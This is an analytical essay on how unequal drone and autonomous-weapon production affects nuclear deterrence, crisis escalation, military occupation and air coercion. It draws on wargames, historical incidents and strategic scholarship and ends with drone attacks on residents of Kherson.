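Most countries have no nuclear weapons to protect them if a neighbour outproduces them. Trinkunas and Lin draw some hope from Ukraine, which has used drones, missiles and other weapons to inflict more than a million casualties and neutralise Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They suggest fewer states may want nuclear weapons if they can defend themselves this well without them.

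Ukraine is a favourable case, because it builds small drones at about the same rate as Russia and receives a lot of foreign help. A country that built a tenth as many drones as its enemy could draw the opposite lesson and try to get a nuclear weapon. That would be slow and could give the enemy a reason for preventive war before the weapon was ready.

The alternative is to rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but an ally usually has less at stake. In the island example, a country would accept an expected loss of 5 to protect ten of its own islands worth 10 in total, but not to protect an ally's islands worth only 3 to it. A nuclear guarantee is therefore more believable against the conquest of a whole country than against nightly drone attacks on its ports.

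An ally can help protect a non-nuclear state against smaller attacks by supplying drones, interceptors and parts, as Ukraine's partners have done. This is more believable than a nuclear threat because the ally doesn't have to risk its own cities over each island or port. But a blockade of a country such as Taiwan could stop these supplies without any attack on the ally.

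## How could a crisis between unequal drone forces escalate?

A crisis is most dangerous when the side that builds drones more slowly fears losing them before it can use them, or when attacks on drones begin to kill people. Governments usually retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew, which makes a single incident easier to contain. But this restraint also lets the side with more drones take more risks with them.

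Escalation means that a conflict becomes more violent or spreads to new places. The shifts in power that tempt states into preventive war usually take years, but a crisis can escalate in days or hours, or in seconds if software makes the decisions.

### Altmann and Sauer's argument

Two German researchers, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how autonomous weapons could start a war that neither government wanted:

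1. **Armies automate to gain speed.** A drone that waits for a distant operator to approve each shot is slower than one that doesn't, so each side leaves more decisions to software.
2. **Swarms meet in a crisis.** Both sides think war may be near and send swarms close to each other. The enemy could destroy any drone that holds its fire, so the software has only a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack.
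3. **The software misreads something.** It might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn for an attack.
4. **The other side's software fires back.** The fighting grows before anyone can check what started it.

During the Cold War, people had some time to check whether a warning was real, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Sunlight on clouds registered as missiles, and training tapes once set off a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet computer reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a malfunction.

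Altmann and Sauer also point to civilian software. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million on Amazon. Automated trading played a large part in the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices, which ended after automatic safeguards paused trading, but no authority can pause a clash between two armies. Rivals also can't test how their weapons will interact, because neither would let the other practise against its real software.

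The way each side programs its drones to respond can affect whether fighting escalates and how quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's software answers an attack with 20 percent more drones than it faced. An attack by one drone would grow to about 95 drones after 25 replies, which would take 50 seconds at two seconds per reply. If a person spent five minutes approving each reply, the same exchange would take about two hours, long enough for the governments to talk. If both sides instead made each reply 10 percent smaller than the attack before it, the exchange would die out. But if only one side did this while the other still added 20 percent, the fighting would grow by 8 percent with each round of two replies, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

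Drones also need time to reach their targets. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone covers one kilometre in 24 seconds and 15 kilometres in six minutes. Very fast exchanges would therefore probably occur mainly between forces that are already close together. Autonomous weapons could destroy two patrols in under a minute, but people would probably still decide whether to go to war over the losses, unless their governments had also automated the larger response.

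### How speed affects leaders

Speed can be dangerous even if every machine works properly. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. In response, they might plan to launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements, which increases the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop looking for its errors.

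Horowitz also explains why governments might avoid these mistakes. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reason to reject software that might start a war by accident. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has pointed out that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat faster as well as victory. The Belfer Center expects American leaders to hold back fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, and to limit autonomous systems to tasks like gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines.

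Autonomy could give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that autonomy could make nuclear operations more reliable if governments use it properly. Unequal production matters because how much time leaders think they have also depends on what they could lose in the first hours.

### What unequal output changes

Altmann and Sauer say that the escalation mechanisms they describe would not apply if only one side had autonomous weapons. Two sides that produce these weapons at different rates would usually both have some, but losing them would affect each side very differently.

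Suppose Country A builds 1,000 drones a day, Country B builds 100, and each has 10,000 in stock. If a surprise attack destroyed half of either country's stock, A could replace its losses in five days, while B would need 50 days.

This gives B more reason to use its drones early. Suppose B would lose 10 in a war it started, but 50 in a war that began with a surprise attack by A. If it loses nothing in peacetime, B does better by striking first whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 percent. A can replace its drones, so it might lose 10 by striking first and only 15 if it waited and B attacked. A would then wait unless it thought the chance of an attack was above 67 percent. But A knows that B is nervous, so A has reason to worry about being attacked.

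Attacking could still be a mistake for B, because it would start a long war against a country that builds ten times as many drones. B's best chance would be a quick gain, such as seizing an island before A can respond.

B also has more reason to **widen the war**. It can't keep trading drone for drone over a disputed sea, so it may gain more by attacking A's drone factories and launch sites. Because people work at those sites, some of which may be deep inside A's territory, a fight between drones at sea could spread to workers in A's homeland.

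Finally, B might **loosen human control**. If it expects A to jam its radio links or destroy its command posts, it could program its drones to attack on their own when they lose contact. A might respond by letting its own software do more without human approval. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events moved faster than people could react. He added that it might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more.

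Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to nuclear powers. If a stronger country's swarms attacked a weaker one's air defences, the weaker country might think the attack was preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces and use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Johnson argues that this belief would be destabilising even if the swarms could not carry out such a strike.

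The faster producer, A, is by contrast tempted to send drones towards the coast of its rival, B, every day, because it can accept losing them. Suppose B builds 50 interceptors a day and needs 1.25 to shoot down each drone. A can use up all of B's new interceptors by sending 40 drones a day, which is 4 percent of A's own output. If B holds its fire to save interceptors, A's drones can map B's defences undisturbed.

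Armed drones can make using force seem less risky because they carry no crew, according to UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In a 2026 student simulation of a Taiwan crisis by the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University, the China team expected the United States and Japan to back down, kept increasing the pressure and set off retaliation it would have preferred to avoid. The simulation was not specifically about drones, but a large supply of expendable machines could encourage the same overconfidence.

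### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence that drones limit escalation. Seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience, played American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

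All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance (about 3 percent) that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew.

The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." These players still wanted to prevent further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Most teams in both groups worried about looking weak, but only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces. Two of those three also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

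Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

The participants in both studies were Americans with military backgrounds, and no opposing team responded to their decisions. Elected leaders might worry more about public opinion, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. Both studies also covered only a single shootdown. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, and thinks countries with small drone fleets may reach that point sooner.

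Drone losses can become a serious threat to a country that has few drones and can't replace them. Suppose two countries each lose ten surveillance drones a week. The one with 1,000 hardly notices, but the one with 60 has none left after six weeks. It can then no longer watch its own coast and has to guess whether an invasion is coming.

Drones may also make incidents more common. Another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggests that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone when they don't expect retaliation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines an autonomous American aircraft ramming a Chinese drone that has flown too close to an American fighter. Nobody dies, but both countries respond by sending more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous.

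Drones raise the overall risk of war if they increase the number of incidents by a larger factor than they reduce the chance that each one starts a war. If crewed patrols lead to two incidents a year, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the yearly risk of war is about 10 percent. If drones reduce the chance to 1 percent per incident, the yearly risk stays about the same with 10 incidents and rises to about 18 percent with 20. A country that can replace thousands of lost drones could easily cause 20 incidents a year.

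### What has happened in real incidents?

Lin-Greenberg and Leys describe several cases that allow a rough comparison between losing machines and endangering people.

| Date | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people | The United States mobilised large forces |
| October 2015 | Turkey shot down a Russian drone | Russia publicly ignored it |
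| November 2015 | Turkey shot down a Russian jet | Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
| January 2016 | Iran detained ten American sailors | Public outcry in the United States |
| December 2016 | China seized an American underwater drone | Muted public reaction |
| June 2019 | Iran shot down an American surveillance drone | The United States launched a cyberattack |

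These cases fit the wargames fairly well, but they differ in more than whether people were aboard. The United States did not attack North Korea in 1969 despite the deaths, so losing a crew does not always lead to strikes. The 2019 case also came closer to war than the table suggests. President Trump prepared air strikes on Iran and said he called them off ten minutes beforehand because killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The World (2022) treats the absence of a crew as the main reason the incident did not become a wider war.

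On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during a large raid on Ukraine. Many were unarmed decoys. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four, and nobody died. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, but Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. Two days later, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern border.

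NATO did not attack the launch sites, and Russia did not retaliate for the drones it lost. Doubt about Russia's intentions may have helped prevent escalation. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence system shoots down a Turkish plane and Russia blames a software malfunction. The United States can't tell whether this is true, but the claim gives it a reason to seek a diplomatic solution.

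The same doubt makes it easier to probe repeatedly. The incursion used about 7 percent of the long-range drones and decoys that Russia's state order calls for each day, and it let Russia observe NATO's reaction. The outcome might have been very different if a drone had killed a family. The incident provides little evidence about machine-speed escalation, because people controlled the aircraft that fired.

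### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, uses a wargame to examine machine decisions. The game pitted China against the United States and its allies in a future where both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the game's main moves.

In a wargame, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began submarine attacks on shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered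 casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. But their more cautious approach left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

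The game shows how losing machines can lead to deaths. China may have considered its attacks low-risk because the ships and aircraft had no crews. But the blockade threatened Japan's trade, and China's opponents eventually killed a crew in response. Lin-Greenberg's players faced only one shootdown and no threat to an ally's economy.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but in the Sasakawa account the main problem was that each side misunderstood the other. The two sides also differed in several ways at once, so a single wargame can't show which difference mattered most.

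Other games have used designs closer to experiments. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomised crisis simulations, run in 2023, in which players were unsure how much AI a rival great power used. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy, and players generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts, a much larger group than in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. An article in War on the Rocks called for more games that researchers can repeat many times to test particular hypotheses. It would be useful to vary how quickly each side could replace its drones, because none of the games above isolated that effect.

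### Can machines send signals and stop when told to?

A government can sometimes end a crisis by showing that it is serious, but sending expendable machines may be a poor way to show it. Military Times reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's wargame players preferred a crewed bomber to a similar uncrewed one because sending a crew showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

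Leys considers what would happen if robotic sentries replaced American soldiers on South Korea's border. A US president would face strong pressure to respond to an attack that killed soldiers, but might not face the same pressure after one that destroyed robots. South Korea could therefore doubt America's promise to defend it. This effect might be small, because players in RAND's game did not necessarily treat replacing crewed forces as a weaker commitment.

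To show resolve, RAND's players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons. When the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, China only watched. In a real crisis, it might not notice the change. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one, because the difference is in the software.

Governments also need to be able to call off their autonomous weapons. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships and then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later, the countries agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser and China breaks off negotiations. Small aerial drones pose less of this risk because their batteries soon run out. Underwater drones can stay on patrol for much longer. The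 Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that ran a wargame about them called Aquatic Tiger, notes that they have limited communications and are harder to trace to their owner than crewed submarines.

### When do cheap machines calm a crisis?

Cheap drones can calm a crisis when both sides can lose some and still fight. A country that can replace a drone by the next morning has little need to let software fire at the first sign of danger. It can accept losses and program its drones to wait for a person to decide whether to fire. A slower producer can do the same if it has enough drones in enough places to keep fighting after a surprise attack, even if its rival builds ten times as many.

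Suppose two countries patrol a strait with unarmed surveillance drones. Their crews work far from the water, each side has plenty of spares, and both can call their drones back. If one side shoots down a drone, the other can protest and send a replacement, because nobody has died and neither side has lost its ability to defend itself.

A small country that keeps all 300 of its attack drones in two depots is in a much worse position. If a rival flies 50 drones towards the depots every night, the small country can't tell which flight will be the real attack, and it may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Each false alarm gives it more reason to move crews closer to the border, launch early or let software make the decision. Using uncrewed weapons usually reduces the pressure on a government to retaliate, but if the depots are next to a barracks, an attack on the drones would also kill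 soldiers and bring that pressure back.

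## Could an occupier rule a defeated population with machines instead of soldiers?

An occupier with enough autonomous weapons could probably stop a defeated population from forming an army or holding large protests. Making people work, pay taxes and report the occupier's enemies is much harder, and machines would help with that only if people who obeyed were reliably safe. Robots that did the work themselves would remove much of this difficulty but would also give the occupier less reason to treat the population well.

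### Why doesn't defeating an army make people obey?

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what its owner wants, while coercion threatens pain to make people do something themselves. An army can seize a railway by brute force, but it needs the cooperation of train drivers and signal crews to run the trains. Brute force can achieve only what requires no cooperation, such as killing people, expelling them or keeping them out of a place.

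A threat needs an assurance that people who comply will be safe, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Schelling illustrates this with the "come-along" hold, which hurts a prisoner who resists and stops hurting when he walks to jail. The hold would be useless if the pain continued either way.

In this view, military victory only puts the winner in a position to threaten the population, and what the winner gains depends on whether the threats work. Denmark suffered little damage in the Second World War, but Schelling argues that the Danes still submitted because Germany could have used violence against them at any time.

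### What has occupation required?

Estimates of troop numbers usually start with Quinlivan (1995), *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. Quinlivan, a RAND researcher, compared the number of soldiers and police with the size of the population they had to control, rather than the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to guard and watch ordinary people. The last column below applies each ratio to a country of 40 million.

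| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 people | Equivalent for 40 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the first months of occupation | 2.2 | 88,000 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 228,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 264,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 800,000 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | 20 | 800,000 |

Quinlivan offered these cases as illustrations, although people often cite 20 per 1,000 as a rule. He also said that sufficient numbers do not guarantee success. The range is wide because the tasks differed. The force in Germany policed a country that had stopped fighting, whereas Britain faced armed insurgents in Malaya.

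An occupier would need more troops than the table suggests, because soldiers need time to rest and retrain. If they serve six months and then have a year away, only a third of the force is deployed at any time, so keeping 800,000 in the country would take 2.4 million. Britain reduced this burden in Malaya by relying on police and special constables, who made up almost two-thirds of the full-time force.

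*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that foreign forces that tried to win "hearts and minds" needed fewer troops per inhabitant than those that relied on coercion. But *Victory without peace* argues that a conqueror in a conventional war cannot expect to win over the people it has defeated. If both are right, a conqueror usually has to rely on coercion, which takes more troops, so machines that could replace soldiers would be especially attractive.

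### Why does information matter more than firepower?

Resistance fighters hide among civilians, and the occupier cannot tell them apart. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, calls this the identification problem. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left. When asked why the government still kept half a million men there, he said nobody knew who the militants were. In Vietnam, the CIA estimated that less than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy.

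Occupiers have mostly solved this problem by relying on local people. Kalyvas cites an estimate that informers supplied over two-thirds of the authorities' intelligence on the Irish Republican Army. But residents will usually inform only if the occupier can protect them from revenge, which requires control of the area and therefore a constant armed presence. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, Germany had fewer than 1,700 men to secure more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, and partisans returned whenever the troops left.

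An occupier that lacks information can still punish people, but it cannot tell who has resisted. Kalyvas calls violence selective when it targets individuals for what they have done, and indiscriminate when it targets them for belonging to a village, a family or an ethnic group. People can avoid selective violence by obeying, but indiscriminate violence can make obedience as dangerous as resistance.

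German terror in Poland sometimes made resistance the safer choice. Members of the underground often had better identity papers than other Poles and had prepared answers to the questions police usually asked. If the Germans arrested them, their organisation might bribe an official or help them disappear. People who had done nothing often relied on their innocence, which gave them little protection.

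*The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* explains why armed groups use indiscriminate violence anyway. It takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and they are more likely to use it when one side is far stronger than the other. An occupier with millions of expendable drones would be far stronger than the population it ruled, so it would be strongly tempted to punish whole neighbourhoods.

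Indiscriminate violence might even work if nobody could protect the victims. Kalyvas expects it to backfire when people can turn to a rival armed group for protection, but he thinks they may become passive when power is so unequal that they have nowhere to turn. He calls his general claim a conjecture, since researchers rarely know how many people would have joined the resistance without the violence. A country that far outproduced its opponent in autonomous weapons might therefore frighten a population into silence, but that would not get services such as the trains running.

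### What could autonomous weapons change?

**Fewer occupiers would die.** Resistance movements have often won by making occupation too painful, even when they could not defeat the occupying army. Schelling's example is the Jewish fighters in Palestine in the 1940s, who could not expel the British by force but could cause enough fear and frustration to influence their decisions. Destroying machines causes much less grief than killing soldiers. If fighters destroyed 1,000 drones a week and each cost $500, the occupier would lose $26 million a year, but nobody would die in those attacks. The fighters would then have more reason to attack local collaborators, or civilians in the occupier's own country.

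**An occupier with autonomous weapons would not need soldiers who might refuse orders.** This is central to Amodei's claim that machines could hold down a population. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after receiving orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Even willing soldiers may tire of killing. Schelling argues that the United States could have exterminated the defenceless Japanese population in 1945 without nuclear weapons, but that Americans had no reason to do it and would not have had the persistence to keep killing once their wartime fury had passed. With autonomous weapons, very few people would need that persistence.

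The argument is stronger for a government repressing its own citizens than for a foreign occupier. The soldiers in Petrograd shared a language and many grievances with the crowd. Foreign troops have fewer such ties. After a German soldier was killed, German patrols in Athens sometimes shot the first 50 people they met in the street. Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has rarely been what mainly protected conquered people. It can also help the occupier, because it may prevent a massacre that would create thousands of new enemies.

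An occupier that replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who write the software, set the rules and control access to the system, and some of them could object or change sides. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army of 800,000, so the occupier could watch them more closely, but each could do much more damage.

**Machines could keep a population under constant surveillance.** A South Vietnamese official complained that government forces visited villages by day but could not protect them at night. Cameras and drones could stay after the soldiers left. Kalyvas finds that armed groups with full control of an area need little violence there, because they can detect disloyalty directly and everyone knows they can. Machines might extend such control to places armies have only been able to visit occasionally.

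Later research suggests that a much stronger side depends less on volunteers for information. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews studies that changed parts of Kalyvas's earlier theory. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries learned about guerrillas mainly from defectors. Israel could target individuals in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. In Vietnam, villages that gave the government more information suffered less indiscriminate violence, which suggests that fear of bombardment made people talk. People still supplied much of the information in these cases, often under pressure, so the studies do not show that sensors could replace them.

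**Punishment could target individuals.** An occupier that knew who had attacked its convoy could leave the neighbours alone. Let *r* be the chance that it punishes someone who resists, *o* the chance that it punishes someone who obeys, and *H* the harm that the punishment does. Obedience then reduces a person's expected harm by:

(*r* − *o*) × *H*

If an occupier punishes 30 percent of resisters and 1 percent of everyone else, obeying lowers a person's risk of punishment by 29 percentage points. If it bombs neighbourhoods and harms 35 percent of resisters and 33 percent of everyone else, obeying lowers the risk by only two points, even though the occupier is using far more violence. Better information about who is resisting could therefore help an occupier more than additional weapons.

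### Could software identify the right people?

Even very accurate software would accuse many innocent people, because most people are not resisters. If 40,000 of the country's 40 million people actively resisted, software that recognised 99 percent of them and wrongly accused 1 percent of everyone else would name 39,600 resisters and 399,600 innocent people. About 91 percent of the people it accused would be innocent.

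If the software wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 4,000 innocent people, or 9 percent of everyone it accused. But an occupation lasts for years. If the software checked everybody once a month and made new mistakes each time, it would accuse about 48,000 innocent people in the first year, more than the total number of resisters.

The software's real accuracy would be hard to measure because the occupier would have no reliable list of resisters to test it against. A camera can record that a man visited a house, but not whether he was delivering bread or a message. Residents could explain the visit, but some would lie. Kalyvas reports that people often denounce others to settle private quarrels, and software trained on such denunciations would repeat their errors.

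People also have to believe that the punishment is selective. An accurate strike that looks random has the same effect on the neighbours as a random one. Suppose a drone kills a woman who was carrying weapons that nobody on her street knew about. Unless the occupier explains what she did and is believed, her neighbours learn only that a drone may kill someone who seems to have done nothing wrong. An occupier that kept its methods secret to prevent evasion would make this problem worse.

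Attack drones are also poorly suited to punishing minor offenses. They can kill or injure, but most breaches of an occupier's rules, such as not paying taxes or breaking curfew, call for milder penalties if people are to still have a reason to obey. Fines and prison sentences require records, hearings and jails. Ground robots might eventually make arrests, but someone would still have to decide what each person had done and what the penalty should be.

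### Are there enough drones?

In a country of 40 million, one drone for every ten people would be 4 million, roughly as many as Ukraine built in 2025. A large producer could build that many, so the number of drones is not the main obstacle.

Keeping a fleet of 4 million drones flying would take many more drones. A small quadcopter typically flies for about half an hour. If each made ten flights a day, it would spend five hours in the air. About 830,000 would then be flying at any moment, or one for every 48 people. If each lasted 500 flights, the occupier would have to replace 80,000 a day, or 29 million a year. That is about four times what Bondar expects Ukraine to build in 2026.

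An occupier could fly its drones less often if fixed cameras and phone records provided most of the surveillance. Flying a tenth as often would cut replacements to about 2.9 million a year. People would still have to repair and recharge the machines. One technician for every 100 drones would mean 40,000 technicians, far fewer than 800,000 soldiers, but they would need guarded places to live and work. Residents could also damage cameras, cut power or stay indoors, where drones see little.

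### Who would do the work and govern?

An occupier that controls the streets still has little control over how well people work. A clerk can lose files, and an engineer can fail to mention that a pump is about to break. If the occupier treated every failure as sabotage, it would also punish honest mistakes, and the best engineers would have more reason to hide their skills.

Governing also takes local knowledge. Someone has to decide who owns a disputed house, which hospital gets a generator and what to do when the harvest fails. In the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans found that reliable mayors and local police helped keep partisans from returning, partly because these officials registered and screened newcomers. Kalyvas argues that relying on such agents divides the native population and can turn an occupation into a civil war.

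Advanced AI could take over many of these tasks. It could speak the local language, keep records and answer millions of complaints, so an occupier might need far fewer officials. But an AI administrator would need accurate information from people who might prefer to mislead it, and the occupier would still have to choose which interests to favour. Local leaders can sometimes persuade people that cooperation is a lesser evil, but people might be less willing to accept that argument from a machine the occupier installed.

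### What could a victor extract?

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argues that ruthless invaders can profit from industrial societies by repressing opposition and making the defeated collaborate. His cases include the German occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He challenges the common view that nationalism turns every modern conquest into a quagmire.

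France under German occupation is his best evidence. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports that French payments to Germany rose from 19.5 percent of GDP in 1940 to 55.5 percent in 1943. These percentages may be somewhat too high because the GDP figures leave out much of the black market. Over the whole occupation, the inflation-adjusted payments totalled about 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP.

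Germany set the amount and left the French government at Vichy to raise it through taxes, borrowing and printing money, so it did not collect most of this money at gunpoint. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* attributes the steady flow to collaboration by most of the remaining elite and passive acceptance by most of the population. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports the researchers' later conclusion that these payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact. Germany relied on French officials for much of the work, which is the part of occupation that attack drones are least able to do.

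Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, raises two objections to Liberman's evidence. First, the cases include only countries that a conqueror managed to defeat, and a population that puts up little fight before defeat may also put up little afterwards. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France. Second, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe seems to have lost money. A 1988 report put the Soviet subsidy to its allies there at $17 billion a year.

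Modern economies may also be harder to plunder. Brooks argues that knowledge-based work and production spread across many countries have together reduced the gains from conquering the most advanced economies, though he does not think any one of these changes is decisive. A victor could seize a drone factory and find that the country supplying its motors had stopped selling them.

Autonomous weapons would lower the cost of repression, which supports Liberman's argument, and they might let a conqueror control a country that would once have been too defiant to hold. They would do much less to make its scientists inventive or its foreign suppliers cooperative. A machine occupation would therefore probably be most profitable where wealth came from mines, farmland or simple manufacturing, and least profitable where it came from people's skills.

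### What if robots replaced the conquered workforce?

A victor with robots that could run mines, farms and factories would no longer need the residents' labour, so strikes and slow work would lose most of their effect. The victor could take what it wanted by what Schelling calls brute force.

Ruling with machines instead of soldiers would be very dangerous for the people who lived there. Schelling observes that coercion leaves room for a bargain only when the victims can do something the coercer values more than their suffering. An occupier that needs nurses, farmers and engineers has to keep them alive and fairly healthy, but one that wants only the land under a city might find it simpler to drive the residents out. Law, conscience, foreign pressure and fear of revenge might still restrain it, but economic interest would restrain it less.

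Robots might also make conquest less tempting. A country whose robot industry doubled every year would gain as much capacity by waiting a year as by capturing an industry equal to its own, and it would avoid a war. It would have more reason to fight over things its robots could not make, such as land, minerals or energy supplies. If AI also did most skilled work, a victor would no longer depend on conquered scientists, but the defeated country could destroy its data centres and erase its software before the victor captured them.

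### Would people surrender to an occupier that used machines?

People who expect harsh treatment after defeat have more reason to keep fighting. Let independence be worth 100 to a country, let life under occupation be worth *S*, and let fighting on cost 15 whether it succeeds or fails. If *p* is the chance of keeping independence, fighting on is the better choice when:

*p* × (100 − *S*) > 15

| Value of life under occupation (*S*) | Chance of success needed to justify fighting on |
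|---|---|
| 80 | 75% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 17% |

If people expect the victor to kill many of them anyway, they also have less to lose by fighting on. With *S* at 10 and a loss of 5 instead of 15, a 6 percent chance of success would be enough.

Machines could lower *S* by making occupation look permanent. Defeated peoples could often hope that the occupier would eventually tire and leave. The Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe partly because it was so expensive. If occupation itself is worth 10 but people see an even chance of regaining independence later, surrender is worth up to 55, and they need at least a 33 percent chance of success to keep fighting. If cheap, tireless machines remove that hope, a 17 percent chance is enough for them to keep fighting. A victor that seems able to control people more completely after surrender may therefore find it harder to persuade them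 to surrender.

Good terms can have the opposite effect. Schelling quotes the instructions that Persian rulers gave their envoys to some Greek cities, which were to promise first that nobody who submitted would suffer for having resisted, and to threaten slavery only if the cities insisted on fighting. Leaders who expect to be executed may still fight on when most of their people would accept defeat, while officials who expect to keep their posts may give in sooner, as many did in France.

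The defeated country also has to believe that the victor will keep its promises after the war. The 1940 armistice left France with its own government, an army of 100,000 and a large zone without German troops. Occhino and colleagues recount that Germany occupied that zone in November 1942, after Allied successes in North Africa had exposed Vichy's military weakness. Germany still needed French officials and workers, which gave it some reason for restraint. A victor whose machines could police the country and run its factories would have less reason for restraint. To make its offer believable, it might have to leave the defeated country enough weapons to resist if the victor broke its word.

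## What has happened when populations were coerced from the air?

Air attacks have often terrorised people and driven them from their homes, but attackers have rarely governed a population without officials, police or troops on the ground. No state has yet ruled a conquered people mainly with autonomous weapons, so the evidence is indirect. Humans chose or approved the targets in every case below, and the attackers had different aims.

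| Case | Who held the ground | What the attacker mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Kherson, Ukraine, since 2024 | Ukraine | To drive residents out, according to UN investigators |
| Gaza, since 2023 | Israel and Hamas, in different areas | To destroy Hamas |
| West Bank | Israel, with Palestinian police in some cities | To suppress armed groups and keep control |
| Pakistan's tribal areas, 2000s and 2010s | Pakistan, weakly | To kill militants |
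| South Vietnam, 1960s and early 1970s | Contested | To weaken a communist insurgency |
| Iraq, 1920s | Britain, with local allies | To make tribes pay taxes and obey |

British Iraq is the closest case to rule from the air. The weapons used in Kherson most resemble mass-produced autonomous weapons, because cheap drones have followed individual residents there day after day.

### Kherson

Russia captured Kherson, a city of nearly 300,000 people, in March 2022 and ran it with soldiers and officials. Ukrainian forces retook it that November, and the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro River. Since mid-2024, Russian pilots on the far bank have attacked residents with small drones, often several times a day.

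The drone pilots steer by live video from up to 25 kilometres away. Some drones drop a grenade and fly back for another, while others explode on impact. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) describes a video in which a drone follows a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle for at least 13 seconds before dropping a munition beside her. She survived with a broken leg and a metal fragment in her neck.

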